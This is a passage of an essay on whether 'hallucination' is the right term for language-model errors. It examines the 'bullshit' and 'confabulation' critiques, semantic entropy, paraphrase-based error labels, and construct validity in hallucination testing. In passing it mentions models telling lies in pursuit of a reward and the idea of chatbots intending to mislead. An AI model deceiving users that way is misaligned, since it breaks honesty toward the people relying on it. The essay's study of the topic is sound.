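A later use of this editorial supports the complaint that "hallucination" is imprecise. While arguing against the word, Hatem and colleagues quoted a definition of AI hallucination that they had asked ChatGPT to give: content "not based on real or existing data" that comes from a model's "extrapolation or creative interpretation of its training data". *Psychological First Aid by AI* (2025) repeats this definition almost word for word, credits it to Hatem and colleagues, and uses it as the basis for hallucination rates.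 The researchers put 49 questions about disaster scenarios to each of two chatbots, and counted 9 hallucinations from ChatGPT-4 (18%) and 24 from Gemini (49%). These included invented names and offers of help available only in the United States, but also role-play and guidelines that nobody had asked for, so the rates apparently count sound advice as a hallucination if it is unrequested.

*The impact of AI hallucination on the chatbot service quality in e-commerce* (2026) defines hallucination just as loosely. Its definition includes text that "deviates from user expectations", so a correct answer that surprised a customer would count as a hallucination.

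### Systems indifferent to truth

In 2024, the University of Glasgow philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater rejected the word "hallucination" on other grounds in a paper called "ChatGPT is bullshit". They took the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech made without concern for whether it is true. A student who talks confidently about a book he hasn't opened is bullshitting in this sense, unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it.

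The three philosophers distinguish soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth, from hard bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead people about what one is doing. They are confident that chatbots produce soft bullshit, and argue more tentatively that chatbots also produce hard bullshit.

They argue that a chatbot produces soft bullshit whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths. If it has some, they presumably come from its design, and its developers designed it to produce text that reads as if a person had written it. Either way, it is indifferent to whether its statements are true. In *ChatGPT isn't 'hallucinating'*, a popular version of the argument in Live Science, they stress that nothing in the process checks the text for truth.

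Hicks, Humphries and Slater draw two objections to "hallucination" from this. The first is that a system must perceive before it can misperceive, which is also the doctors' point. The second is that a false answer is not a breakdown, because a model produces false sentences in the same way as true ones. The second objection is weaker because it assumes that hallucinating is quite different from perceiving in people. Some philosophers think so, but Slade and Bentall's account, in which a person who hallucinates mistakes ordinary imagined material for real, suggests otherwise.

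Several philosophers have replied to the Glasgow account. Wyatt's *Output first* sets out the objections of David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan, who agree that chatbots sometimes produce bullshit but would judge the output rather than the process. Developers train many models to give correct answers, so it is misleading to call those models wholly indifferent to truth. The account also fails to separate good output from bad. Wyatt compares a chatbot that lists five recent articles on a philosophical topic, none of which exists, with one that reads a draft paper and finds real flaws its author had missed. By the Glasgow definition, both replies are bullshit. The definition may be acceptable as philosophy, but it is useless for measurement because it would give every model a bullshit rate of 100%.

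*ChatGPT is not bullshit* (Routledge, 2025) compares a language model to a compass. A compass responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, yet it helps people find geographic north. Similarly, the most probable next word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" also makes the sentence true. How well this works depends on the training text and on later adjustments to the model. A model is unreliable on subjects that its training text barely covers, just as a compass is unreliable near the magnetic poles.

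Routledge also argues that Frankfurt's bullshitter has an ulterior motive, which a chatbot lacks. An actor rehearsing a script is indifferent to whether the lines are true, but nobody accuses actors of bullshitting. This argument works better against hard bullshit than against soft bullshit, which Hicks, Humphries and Slater defined so that it needs no motive. In his academic paper, *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (2025), Routledge argues that earlier replies, including Gunkel and Coghlan's, had not fully answered Hicks, Humphries and Slater on their own terms.

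Current test results suggest that a model's output has some connection with the truth. Gemini 4 Argon, for example, rarely gives a wrong answer on AA-Omniscience when it can't give a right one. It could not abstain so selectively if its output had no connection with the truth. Hicks, Humphries and Slater could reply that training has merely made "I don't know" the likely text in those cases, and that the model still cares about nothing. That may be so, but a test scores what a model writes, regardless of what it cares about.

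Wyatt's own proposal is easier to turn into a test. He would call an assertion bullshit if someone offers it as a contribution to an inquiry and it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. The list of non-existent articles is bullshit by this standard, while the comments on the draft paper are not. But the standard also applies to some statements that are not false. In an example Wyatt borrows from the philosopher Florian Cova, a waiter describes sardines in oil as "the Prince of the Seas", which is loosely true but doesn't help a hungry tourist. To score a chatbot this way, a tester would have to know what each user wanted to find out.

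### When a score depends on the clinical meaning

The doctors are right that language models do not hallucinate in the clinical sense, if we make the ordinary assumption that a program trained on text has no sensory experiences. But hallucination scores would be faulty for that reason only if the scores, or the ways people use them, relied on the clinical sense.

Most hallucination scores do not depend on whether a model can perceive. Wyatt quotes a 2025 statement in which OpenAI describes hallucinations as cases where a model "confidently generates an answer that isn't true". A tester can compare an answer with a reference without deciding whether the model perceives anything. Vectara could rename its ranking "unsupported summaries" without changing any of the numbers in it.

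Some uses of a hallucination score do rely on the clinical meaning of the word. Suppose a hospital buys software that summarizes medical records and has a reported hallucination rate of 2%. The staff think of a patient who occasionally sees things that aren't there but otherwise sees the world correctly, so they check the summaries for invented findings and trust the rest. The software then leaves out a penicillin allergy. An omission adds nothing unsupported, so the software could leave out allergies every day and still have a 2% rate. The score is accurate, but the staff have mistaken it for a measure of how well the software captures the record.

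Psychologists would treat this as a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. A count of unsupported claims can be a valid measure of those claims but a poor measure of contact with reality. The critics' argument therefore applies when people present a hallucination score as evidence of something like a symptom, or compare it with the rate at which patients hallucinate, but it doesn't challenge the count as a measure of unsupported claims.

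### Counting errors by type

A tester who accepted Østergaard and Nielbo's advice would replace the single hallucination rate with a rate for each type of error. Judges would label each error from a fixed list of types. Hatem and colleagues describe a case where this would help. A chatbot wrote a medical paper with references whose titles were invented but whose PubMed numbers, which identify papers in a medical database, belonged to other, real papers. Judges keeping a single count might record one hallucination for each reference, whereas judges counting by type would record an invented title and a misassigned number. Software can catch the misassigned number by looking it up.

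*Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026) reports errors in roughly this way. The researchers asked several visual language models to interpret medical scans, with and without clinical information about the patient. They counted fabricated findings separately from cases where a model misidentified the scan type or body part.

| | Without clinical information | With clinical information |
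|---|---|---|
| Responses | 1,260 | 1,260 |
| Fabricated findings | 1,026 (81.4%) | 849 (67.4%) |
| Misidentifications | 86 (6.8%) | 31 (2.5%) |

Clinical information reduced fabricated findings by about a sixth and misidentifications by almost two thirds. The overall hallucination rate does not show this difference because it equals the rate of fabricated findings (1,875 of 2,520 responses, or 74.4%). The models included Gemini 2.0, which is now old, so the rates themselves are a poor guide to current systems.

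Hicks, Humphries and Slater warned that people who believe a model is seeing things will try to fix it by improving what it "sees", for example by connecting it to a database. They judged in 2024 that such attempts had failed. In the radiology test, better input did help, but two thirds of the responses still contained a fabricated finding.

Testers can count errors by type and still use the word "hallucination". *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* (2026), a review of medical research, sorts errors into factual hallucinations, conflicts with the input, conflicts with the context and invented citations.

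Replacing "hallucination" with another word does not guarantee a better count. *Identification of quality and safety concerns in AI chatbot responses* (2026) rated 90 chatbot answers about procedural sedation, the use of drugs to keep patients calm during a procedure, for "confabulation". It found a minor confabulation in 84 answers, a moderate one in two and a major one in none. "Minor" included answers that were generally accurate but simplified or incomplete. Combining the categories would give a confabulation rate of 96%, although the researchers judged none of the answers seriously misleading.

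Errors are easier to name than their causes. The medical review cites a study, whose first author is also called Kim, that linked more than 64% of hallucinations to faulty reasoning rather than missing knowledge. The reviewers advise caution because the figure comes from one study and one set of questions. Anyone can check whether a reference exists, but a judge needs evidence that the model had the relevant knowledge before blaming an error on reasoning. Tests can therefore already use labels such as "invented reference", while "hasty generalization" would need further experiments on the model. Routledge also wants names for particular kinds of bad output and suggests "botsplaining" for confident explanations without any basis and "botlicking" for flattery.

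### Stigma, trust and blame

Critics also make two practical claims: that the word harms people who hallucinate, and that it distorts how the public trusts and blames AI systems. Researchers could test both with surveys or experiments, but the critics mostly argue only that these effects are plausible. Hatem and colleagues call the term stigmatising without offering data. Østergaard and Nielbo say only that it may be stigmatising, as does the linguist Annette Gerstenberg, whose paper is the subject of the University of Potsdam's *Towards a critical examination of the term hallucination* (2025).

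The worry about stigma is reasonable. The e-commerce paper describes a hallucinating person as "in a pathological state" and completely disconnected from reality. This is a poor description of someone like Nicolai, who knew that his apparitions were unreal, and it now reaches e-commerce researchers. But a stereotype can circulate without anyone having measured its harm. Gerstenberg also traces the metaphorical use of the word in everyday language, so a researcher would have to separate the effect of AI headlines from the effect of older phrases like "you must be hallucinating". Constant use of the word for ordinary software errors might even weaken its link with madness.

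Hatem and colleagues also claim that the word "hallucination" stigmatises AI systems themselves. This is hard to reconcile with their preference for "misinformation", which they recommend because it does not attribute lifelike qualities to software.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater predicted that "hallucination" would feed hype among enthusiasts and cause needless alarm among the public. Hype would raise trust and alarm would lower it, so almost any change in trust could seem to confirm the prediction. Hicks also hoped that the word "bullshit" would put students off using chatbots, according to Times Higher Education's *Blind faith in tech bros driving cheating, say ChatGPT critics*. Routledge thinks such language is counterproductive in universities, and cites a survey by Sevanta in which 88% of undergraduates in 2025 had used generative AI for an assessment, up from 53% in 2024. The new word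 did not stop students from using chatbots, but the survey can't show whether it slowed them down, because it did not compare students who had met the argument with students who hadn't.

Some critics fear that the term "hallucination" lets companies shift blame to their models. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in February 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages after its chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, and rejected the airline's defence that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Customers may assign blame differently than the tribunal did.

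A fairly simple experiment could test both claims directly. Researchers could randomly assign readers to versions of a news story about a chatbot and a non-existent court case, differing only in whether the chatbot "hallucinated" the case, "made it up" or "gave false information". They would then ask readers how much they trusted the chatbot, who was at fault, and how willing they would be to work alongside someone who hears voices. One story may be too little to change anyone's view of people who hear voices, so a null result on that question would be weaker evidence than a positive one.

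## The view that the errors should be measured as confabulation

Other critics agree that "hallucination" is the wrong word but think psychiatry has the right one, "confabulation." Confabulation is a failure of memory rather than perception, so a system doesn't need senses to confabulate. Smith and colleagues say that a language model makes things up but doesn't see things that aren't there.

Smith and colleagues point to two similarities between patients and models. A confabulating patient reconstructs the past from existing knowledge, expectations and context, and a model generates its answer from patterns in its training text and the prompt. Neither the patient nor the model detects that the false details are false. The researchers concede that "confabulation" is less familiar and less evocative than "hallucination".

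They also hope the comparison will guide the design of AI systems. Confabulation often accompanies damage to the right side of the brain, and they liken a language model to an unchecked left hemisphere, confident and too literal. In this analogy, a person who reviews the model's work serves as the right hemisphere. Such review is sensible in a hospital, but it would be equally sensible whatever the errors were called, and recommending it doesn't help a tester decide what to count.

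The term "confabulation" gained official backing in July 2024, when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) listed it among twelve risks of generative AI. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a voluntary guide, describes confabulation as "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead users, and treats "hallucinations" and "fabrications" as colloquial names for the same thing. NIST records in a footnote the complaint that these two names attribute human characteristics to software, but does not mention that the same complaint could be made against "confabulation".

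NIST's fuller definition is much broader, adding output that diverges from the prompt or other input and output that contradicts what the model said earlier. Confident falsehood, unfaithfulness to a source and self-contradiction are three of the four meanings of "hallucination" that Kim and colleagues found in their audit. A tester could therefore adopt NIST's term "confabulation" without changing how they count errors.

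### How clinicians test for confabulation

Clinicians test for confabulation with tools such as the Confabulation Battery, developed by the memory researcher Gianfranco Dalla Barba. An examiner asks about personal facts, particular episodes in the patient's life, the current time and place, and general knowledge. The examiner also asks questions about episodes and facts to which the right answer is "I don't know."

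*Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* (Kopelman, 2023) describes a 61-year-old man with Korsakoff's syndrome who was in a London hospital in the early 2000s but thought the year was 1976. He confabulated most on questions about episodes, and he also confabulated often on the "don't know" questions about episodes. For example, he said he had worked as an aircraft technician the year before, but he had held that job 30 years earlier. On a "don't know" question about general knowledge, he said that Marilyn Monroe's father had been a chauffeur.

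To score most of the battery, the examiner has to know the patient's real history. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* (Dalla Barba and La Corte, 2015) compares two patients' accounts of how their illnesses began. One said she had a sore throat and couldn't go to school, so her mother called the doctor. The other reported waking with a severe headache and starting to vomit. Both accounts are plausible until the examiner learns that the first patient is 67. In the studies the paper reviews, bizarre or implausible stories made up less than 5% of confabulations. Most were habits or repeated events that the patient mistook for a single, specific event.

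The "don't know" questions, such as what Monroe's father did for a living, are easier to score because the examiner doesn't have to find out the answers. This makes them the part of the battery that would transfer best to language models, but the questions would have to change because a model's training text may well mention Monroe's father.

Clinical measures of confabulation don't always agree either. *Identification and Evaluation of Neuropsychological Tools*, a review of tests for people with alcohol-related cognitive impairment, covers a scale on which carers rate the confabulation they observe. The scale distinguished patients with Korsakoff's syndrome from other patients with alcohol problems better than Dalla Barba's battery did. But the carers knew the diagnoses, which may have influenced their ratings.

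### Wrong answers that vary

AI researchers who adopted the clinical word "confabulation" developed their own measures. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use the word for fluent claims that are "both wrong and arbitrary". An answer is arbitrary if it changes with irrelevant details, such as the random seed (the number that determines the random choices in sampling). For example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets might sometimes correctly name the protein mutation G12C and sometimes wrongly name G12D. Farquhar and colleagues exclude consistent errors learned from false training data, lies told in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. They think grouping all of these under "hallucination" is unhelpful because the causes differ.

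Their measure, semantic entropy, takes three steps:

1. Put the same question to the model several times with different random seeds. Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers per question in their main experiments.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer to a question about the capital of France. Another language model makes these judgements.
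3. Estimate the probability *p* of each group and compute the entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*.

In the simplest version, *p* is a group's share of the answers. Suppose a model is asked ten times when a bridge opened, and it answers 1931 four times, 1932 three times and 1934 three times. With natural logarithms, the entropy is −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or about 1.09 nats. Ten different years would give the maximum, ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. If the model answers 1931 all ten times, *p* is 1 and the entropy is 0. The formula doesn't involve the correct year, so an entropy of 0 can mean either that the model gives the correct year every time or that it makes the same mistake every time.

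Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on five sets of questions and six models, all now old. They measured how often a randomly chosen correct answer looked more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, while entropy computed from the exact wording scored 0.691 and the two other methods scored just under 0.70. Semantic entropy also needs no reference answers once it is in use, which helps when nobody knows the right answer.

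This experiment shows that semantic entropy predicts errors in general, but it does not directly show that the method picks out arbitrary ones, because the test counted every wrong answer, whatever its cause. Farquhar and colleagues infer from the high score that arbitrary errors were common. That inference is reasonable for these models, which had to answer some questions without the accompanying passages, but the proportion of arbitrary errors could be quite different in current systems.

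The grouping step can also go wrong. When one model gave the launch date of BSkyB's digital service sometimes as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998, the method put the two answers into separate groups and wrongly flagged a confabulation.

Li and Du (2026) still use the word in this sense in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, describing confabulated answers as "arbitrary or mutually inconsistent across repeated generations". *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* suggests semantic entropy as a safety gate for clinical work, on the grounds that an answer is more trustworthy when the samples agree. This is true on average, but if a model had learned an outdated drug dose and repeated it in all ten samples, the gate would let it through.

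### Wrong answers that persist

Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" for something close to the opposite, although Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. They say a model confabulates when it gets a question wrong however the tester words it. If some rewording produces the right answer, they call the original error a "semantic illusion". The name comes from an experiment in which people were asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. They readily answered "two", despite knowing that it was Noah's ark. Such an error resembles a clinical illusion, in which a person misperceives an object that is really there, because the model does have the relevant knowledge.

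The tester first asks the original question. If the model answers correctly, there is no error to label. Otherwise the tester tries paraphrases, different instructions and different sampling settings, none of which may add a hint, and then applies one of three labels:

- **Semantic illusion:** at least one attempt produces the correct answer.
- **Expressed uncertainty:** no attempt produces the correct answer, and in at least one the model says that it is unsure or doesn't know.
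- **Confabulation:** every attempt produces a wrong answer with no expression of uncertainty.

Kim and colleagues count semantic illusions and confabulations as hallucinations, but not expressed uncertainty. If a model replies "I don't know" to the original question and then answers a paraphrase correctly, they label this a "semantic illusion", so it counts as a hallucination even though the model may have said nothing false. This conflicts with their own definition of a hallucination as a confident error.

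They tried 30 paraphrases per question and found that about ten gave fairly stable labels, which agreed with the labels from the full set at about 0.8 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They recommend using ten, with the model set to choose its most probable words or close to it. More paraphrases can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so they advise treating any confabulation rate as an upper limit on how often the knowledge is out of reach.

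Testing ten paraphrases of a question will still miss some semantic illusions. For the median semantic illusion, one of the two models tested answered only 17% of paraphrases correctly, and the other only 13%. At 13%, a model would answer all ten independent paraphrases incorrectly about a quarter of the time (0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.25), so the question would not be labelled a semantic illusion.

Such low rates could also result from chance. A model guessing at random among eight plausible answers would be right about 13% of the time, and the rule would count it as knowing the answer. Kim and colleagues checked that their paraphrases didn't give away the answers, but that doesn't rule out lucky guesses.

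### Fourteen methods on two models

Kim and colleagues then used these labels to evaluate 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. They tested two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on closed-book trivia and factual questions. They labelled the errors twice, first with the models instructed only to answer, and then with the models also instructed to say "I don't know" if uncertain.

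| Label | Answer-only instructions | "I don't know" instruction added |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 36% | 4% |
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% |

One extra instruction cut the share of confabulations by a factor of nine, partly because a single admission of uncertainty in any attempt changes the label. Anyone comparing two models' confabulation rates would need to know whether both were allowed to abstain.

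Seven of the methods rely on signs of uncertainty in what the model writes, in differences between its answers, or in its internal activity. The next table gives their average results. "Missed" is the share of errors the methods failed to flag, and "corrected" is the share of flagged errors they fixed.

| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed, answer-only labels | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
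| Missed, "I don't know" added | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |
| Corrected, answer-only labels | 3.9% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| Corrected, "I don't know" added | 2.2% | 30.4% | 0.4% |

The methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged but hardly any of the confabulations. The evidence on detection is less clear. On the first set of labels, these seven methods missed confabulations and semantic illusions about equally often. On the second, they missed confabulations more often, but the methods varied so widely that the average is a poor guide to any one of them. They were best at flagging expressed uncertainty, which Kim and colleagues don't count as hallucination. A hallucination detector could therefore score well largely by flagging answers such as "I don't know".

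Selecting questions that no rewording fixes and then finding that they are hard to fix may seem circular. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods were given only the original question, and that even methods that don't use paraphrases corrected fewer confabulations. This answers only part of the objection, because a model that fails 30 paraphrases probably lacks the knowledge that a better prompt could draw out. The results for methods that supply outside knowledge are more informative, because these methods could in principle provide what the model lacked. They corrected about 20% of the confabulations they flagged, more than any other group of methods, but still did better on semantic illusions. Apparently, much of the knowledge they added was not what the model needed.

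### The same answers under both definitions

The two measures can produce opposite results for the same behaviour. In each row of this table, the model's first answer to the original question was wrong.

| The model's further answers | Semantic entropy | Label from Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The same wrong answer to every repetition and every paraphrase | 0 | Confabulation |
| Several different wrong answers and never the right one | Above 0 | Confabulation |
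| A mixture of right and wrong answers to the original wording | Above 0 | Semantic illusion |
| The same wrong answer to the original wording, but the right one to a paraphrase | 0 | Semantic illusion |

Both papers would apply "confabulation" only to the second row, but the sotorasib answers, which Farquhar and colleagues chose to illustrate it, belong in the third.

Suppose that model A gives the same wrong answer every time it is asked each of 20 questions. Model B's answers to the same kind of test vary between right and wrong, but its first answer to each of its 20 questions happens to be wrong. Farquhar and colleagues' definition would count confabulation on none of A's questions and all 20 of B's, while Kim and colleagues' definition would count it on all 20 of A's and none of B's. Semantic entropy was not among the 14 methods, so the experiments don't show how often the two measures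 would disagree in practice.

The clinical definition can't settle which is right, because it doesn't require a patient's story to change or to stay the same. Kim and colleagues appeal to the clinical origin of "confabulation", which they connect with missing or inaccessible memories. That connection is weaker than it seems, because Kopelman's patient had been an aircraft technician and remembered it, but put the memory in the wrong decade. His error is closer to misapplied knowledge than to missing knowledge.

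Dalla Barba and La Corte also report that patients who have completely lost the hippocampus (a structure essential for memory) on both sides of the brain have amnesia but do not confabulate. People who confabulate have at least part of it intact. A gap in memory is therefore not enough to produce a confabulation.

### Memory, belief and false training data

"Confabulation" may also imply consciousness, the problem that made critics reject "hallucination". Smith and colleagues list the lack of that implication as an advantage of the word, but Dalla Barba and La Corte explain confabulation as a distortion of "temporal consciousness", a person's awareness of their own past, present and future. Theirs is only one theory, but simpler clinical definitions also refer to false memories. A language model has no childhood or previous job to misremember, so the sections of the Confabulation Battery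 that produced the most striking answers in Kopelman's patient would have nothing to test.

The word "confabulation" also suggests that the speaker believes what they are saying. *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* describes a 77-year-old woman who told her doctors about journeys she had never made. When they asked why there were no photographs, she gave plausible explanations. Models can behave similarly, and NIST warns of invented reasoning and citations that appear to support a wrong answer. But a model produces the justification by the same process as the answer, so the justification is weak evidence that the model believes anything.

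Supporters of the term "confabulation" can reply that they mean only that models behave like patients who confabulate, presenting false details as true with no sign of doubt. If so, the comparison is fair, but a tester could just as well count "confident false statements" without using a clinical term.

A more practical difficulty is that errors have different causes. If a student's textbook gives the wrong date for a battle and she repeats it in an exam, she is misinformed, not confabulating. Farquhar and colleagues exclude the equivalent errors in models. Kim and colleagues' rule can't exclude them, because a model that has learned a popular myth may repeat it under every paraphrase. If the answer key is wrong, a model that consistently answers correctly would get the same label. Kim and colleagues offer missing or inaccessible knowledge only as a hypothesis about the cause, and say that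 the labels are diagnostics, not fixed properties of a model.

A tester would need to examine the training text or look for evidence inside the model to tell whether an error came from ignorance or misinformation. Semantic entropy doesn't identify the cause either, since answers can also vary because a question is ambiguous. Names such as "unstable error" and "persistent error" would describe what each test observes without diagnosing its cause, and would have avoided the two papers' use of one word for such different things.

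### Confabulation as storytelling

Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, prefer the clinical word for a different reason. They think some of the behaviour is worth keeping. People often fill gaps in what they know with a coherent story, and *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* notes that healthy people can confabulate too. Sui and colleagues define a model's confabulation as a similar "narrative impulse", which turns the available information into a consistent story even when there are too few facts to support one.

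They tested this by training a classifier on Reddit posts to recognise stories, then using it to score replies from three collections of dialogues. A score near 1 means the text reads very much like a story.

| Collection | Hallucinated replies | Truthful replies |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | 0.620 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | 0.658 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | 0.655 | 0.638 |

Hallucinated replies scored higher in all three datasets, but the comparison is weaker evidence about language models than it seems. People wrote the labeled replies in FaithDial, and BEGIN mixes human replies with those of older models such as GPT-2. HaluEval's hallucinated replies do come from ChatGPT, but the gap there is only 0.017.

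Sui and colleagues also found that more story-like replies tended to be more coherent. The relationship was statistically significant but extremely weak (pseudo-R² of 0.004), so knowing how story-like a reply was hardly helped to predict its coherence. They acknowledge that they haven't shown that storytelling causes coherence or benefits users.

Even if a storytelling score is as valuable as its proponents claim, it would not measure the errors that other researchers want to measure. A model can give the wrong year for a bridge without telling a story, and an accurate account of how the bridge was built could get a high score. A novelist might want a model that readily tells stories, and a radiologist would want one that doesn't invent findings, but neither could use a "confabulation rate" to identify the right model.

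## The view that hallucination is a technical term with its own rules

Many AI researchers would not use either clinical word to decide what they count. They treat "hallucination" as a technical term, and think its origin in psychiatry places no obligation on people who use it in computing. Computing also borrowed "virus" from biology, and nobody objects when security companies count infections without applying the biological definition. Their count is good if it helps people protect their computers. By the same reasoning, we should judge a hallucination score by how well it serves its purpose, such as helping a hospital choose software that won't add invented findings to a patient's record. Liu, Gangal and colleagues also argue in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2026) that the word will stay in use, so they think it more realistic to define it well than to ban it.

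### From a loose idea to a score

Judging a score by its purpose is harder than it sounds, because every score results from several separate decisions. Social scientists have long had this problem with things that nobody can observe directly, such as democracy or intelligence. Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, urged political scientists to keep disputes about a concept apart from problems in measuring it. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt their scheme to generative AI. It has four levels, which for hallucination might look like this:

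1. The background concept is everything people associate with the word, including voices in an empty room, invented court cases and summaries that contradict an article.
2. The systematized concept is an explicit definition, such as "a claim in a summary that the source article does not support".
3. The measurement instruments are the practical tools: the instructions for judges, the software that splits a summary into claims, and the rule for combining the judgements.
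4. The measurements are the resulting scores, such as 5% of claims.

Wallach and colleagues think AI researchers often jump from the first level to the third. Data labellers then have to rely on their own idea of the concept. For example, two widely used tests of stereotyping left paid online workers to decide whether a true generalisation about a social group is a stereotype.

Jacobs and Wallach point out in *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) that even height requires a definition. Someone has to decide whether hair and shoes count, and for a person who uses a wheelchair, sitting height may matter more than standing height. A doctor tracking a child's growth would leave the shoes out, an engineer designing a doorway would include them, and neither would be wrong. Similarly, a tester who checks summaries against articles and one who checks trivia answers against the facts could both be measuring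 hallucination correctly, provided each states their definition.

In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 tests of language models, covering hallucination and many other subjects. About 78% of the papers presenting these tests defined what they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity.

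### Where the clinical definition can enter

The clinical definition is part of the background concept whether or not anyone wants it to be. A tester can also include part of it in the explicit definition, for example by requiring a missing stimulus but not a perception. The tester would need a reason for that choice, and psychiatrists' earlier use of the word isn't relevant to any purpose a test might serve.

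Once the definition is fixed, psychiatric criteria have no further bearing on the instruments. If the tester has decided to count unsupported claims, a judge who doesn't count one because it isn't "vivid" has made a mistake. Wallach and colleagues also warn against giving AI systems tests designed for people without first working out what the results would mean.

Clinical ideas can become relevant again when someone checks whether the scores are valid. Jacobs and Wallach treat construct validity as a matter of degree and divide it into seven aspects. Content validity is the extent to which a measure covers the whole concept it is supposed to capture, so the clinical definition matters here only if the tester claims to measure the clinical concept. Consequential validity concerns the effects of using the measure, which could include stigma or a hospital's misplaced trust. The comparison with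 computer viruses fails here because people may well draw conclusions about a model's grip on reality from its "hallucination rate", while hardly anyone draws conclusions about influenza from a count of infected laptops.

Other aspects depend on data rather than dictionary definitions. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two of them. Scores on tests of the same thing should correlate (convergent validity), and they should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on tests of something else (discriminant validity). Scores on two hallucination tests that share a definition should therefore correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on, say, an arithmetic test.

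### A scale for what users perceive

A different purpose can lead to a different instrument. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) wanted to know how reliable a chatbot seems to its users, so in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* they wrote a questionnaire of ten statements, two on each of five topics: factual accuracy, sources, logic, deceptive presentation and response to correction. One statement in each pair is favourable to the chatbot and the other is unfavourable. Users rate each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

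The score for a topic is (*p* − *n*)/4, where *p* is the rating of the favourable statement and *n* is the rating of the unfavourable one. A user who agrees that "the response was factually reliable" (+1) and strongly disagrees that the chatbot often made things up (−2) gives the chatbot a factual accuracy score of 0.75. The overall score is the average of the five topic scores and ranges from −1 to 1.

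In October and November 2025, 193 people each tried two of five chatbots. They asked at least three questions whose answers they could check and at least three trick questions, such as a request for the career of a made-up chemist and critical quotations about his "Finch constant". The chatbots averaged 0.34 for factual accuracy and 0.09 for deceptive presentation, where a low score means that errors were hard to spot. The ratings were internally consistent (Cronbach's alpha of 0.87), although the trick questions spread the scores out, which tends to raise alpha.

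Nobody checked the chatbots' answers independently, so the study can't show how often they were wrong. A chatbot whose false answers convinced everyone would get an excellent score. Müller and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the scale does not detect hallucinations. They add that it should be renamed or restructured if its scores correlate with measured factual accuracy at less than 0.2. They don't base their definition of hallucination on psychiatry, which they cite only to support their method, as evidence that standard questionnaires can measure subjective experiences.

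The scale's main weakness, which is also unrelated to psychiatry, is that it could give the same rating to a chatbot that gives no references and one that fabricates them. One statement reads, in part, "The LLM often omitted sources or invented them", and users agreed with it in 34% of evaluations.

### Too many definitions

Critics can reply that researchers have been free to define hallucination for years, and that this has caused confusion. The audits of usage found no consistent definition. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues) describes inconsistent definitions as a major challenge for building hallucination tests, and *Machine Mirages* (Tembine, 2025) criticizes some definitions of AI errors for contradicting one another.

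This argument supports explicit definitions but gives little reason to prefer clinical ones. The psychiatric manuals disagree about what counts as a hallucination, so testers who deferred to psychiatry would still have to choose a definition. "Confabulation" also began as a clinical term, and two groups of AI researchers gave it nearly opposite meanings.

Tembine's *Machine Mirages* lists more than thirty kinds of machine error and proposes formal mathematical definitions for them, but it keeps clinical names for several. Its informal descriptions use "illusion" for vivid, unreal content, which is closer to what a psychiatrist would call a hallucination. This does no harm to readers who work from the formulas, but many will rely on the names instead.

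Explicit definitions also leave some disagreements unresolved. Jacobs and Wallach found that researchers who seemed to disagree about formulas for fairness actually disagreed about what fairness should mean. Testers can disagree in the same way about whether a chatbot has hallucinated when it corrects an outdated drug dose in a hospital's own guideline. Stating the definitions at least shows them what they disagree about.

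### Truth relative to a reference world

The most developed technical definition comes from Liu and colleagues, who first published it in December 2025. They define hallucination as inaccurate world modelling that a user can observe in the output. In their opening example, a model is given the passage "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asked where Holmes lives. It replies that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies factual questions might not, because it is true.

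Liu and colleagues think every hallucination test makes three choices, often without stating them:

- The reference world, *W*, is whatever the test treats as the truth. Formally it consists of possible states of the world, possible histories of interaction, and rules about which combinations of the two are allowed.
- The view, *V*, is the part of that world that the model can see.
- The conflict policy, *P*, says which source wins when two disagree.

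The tester splits the model's output *y* into a set of claims, *C*(*y*). A truth function, *T*, labels each claim *c* as true, false or unknown, given the input *x*, the reference world and the conflict policy. The output contains a hallucination if and only if *T*(*x*, *c*) = false for at least one claim in *C*(*y*).

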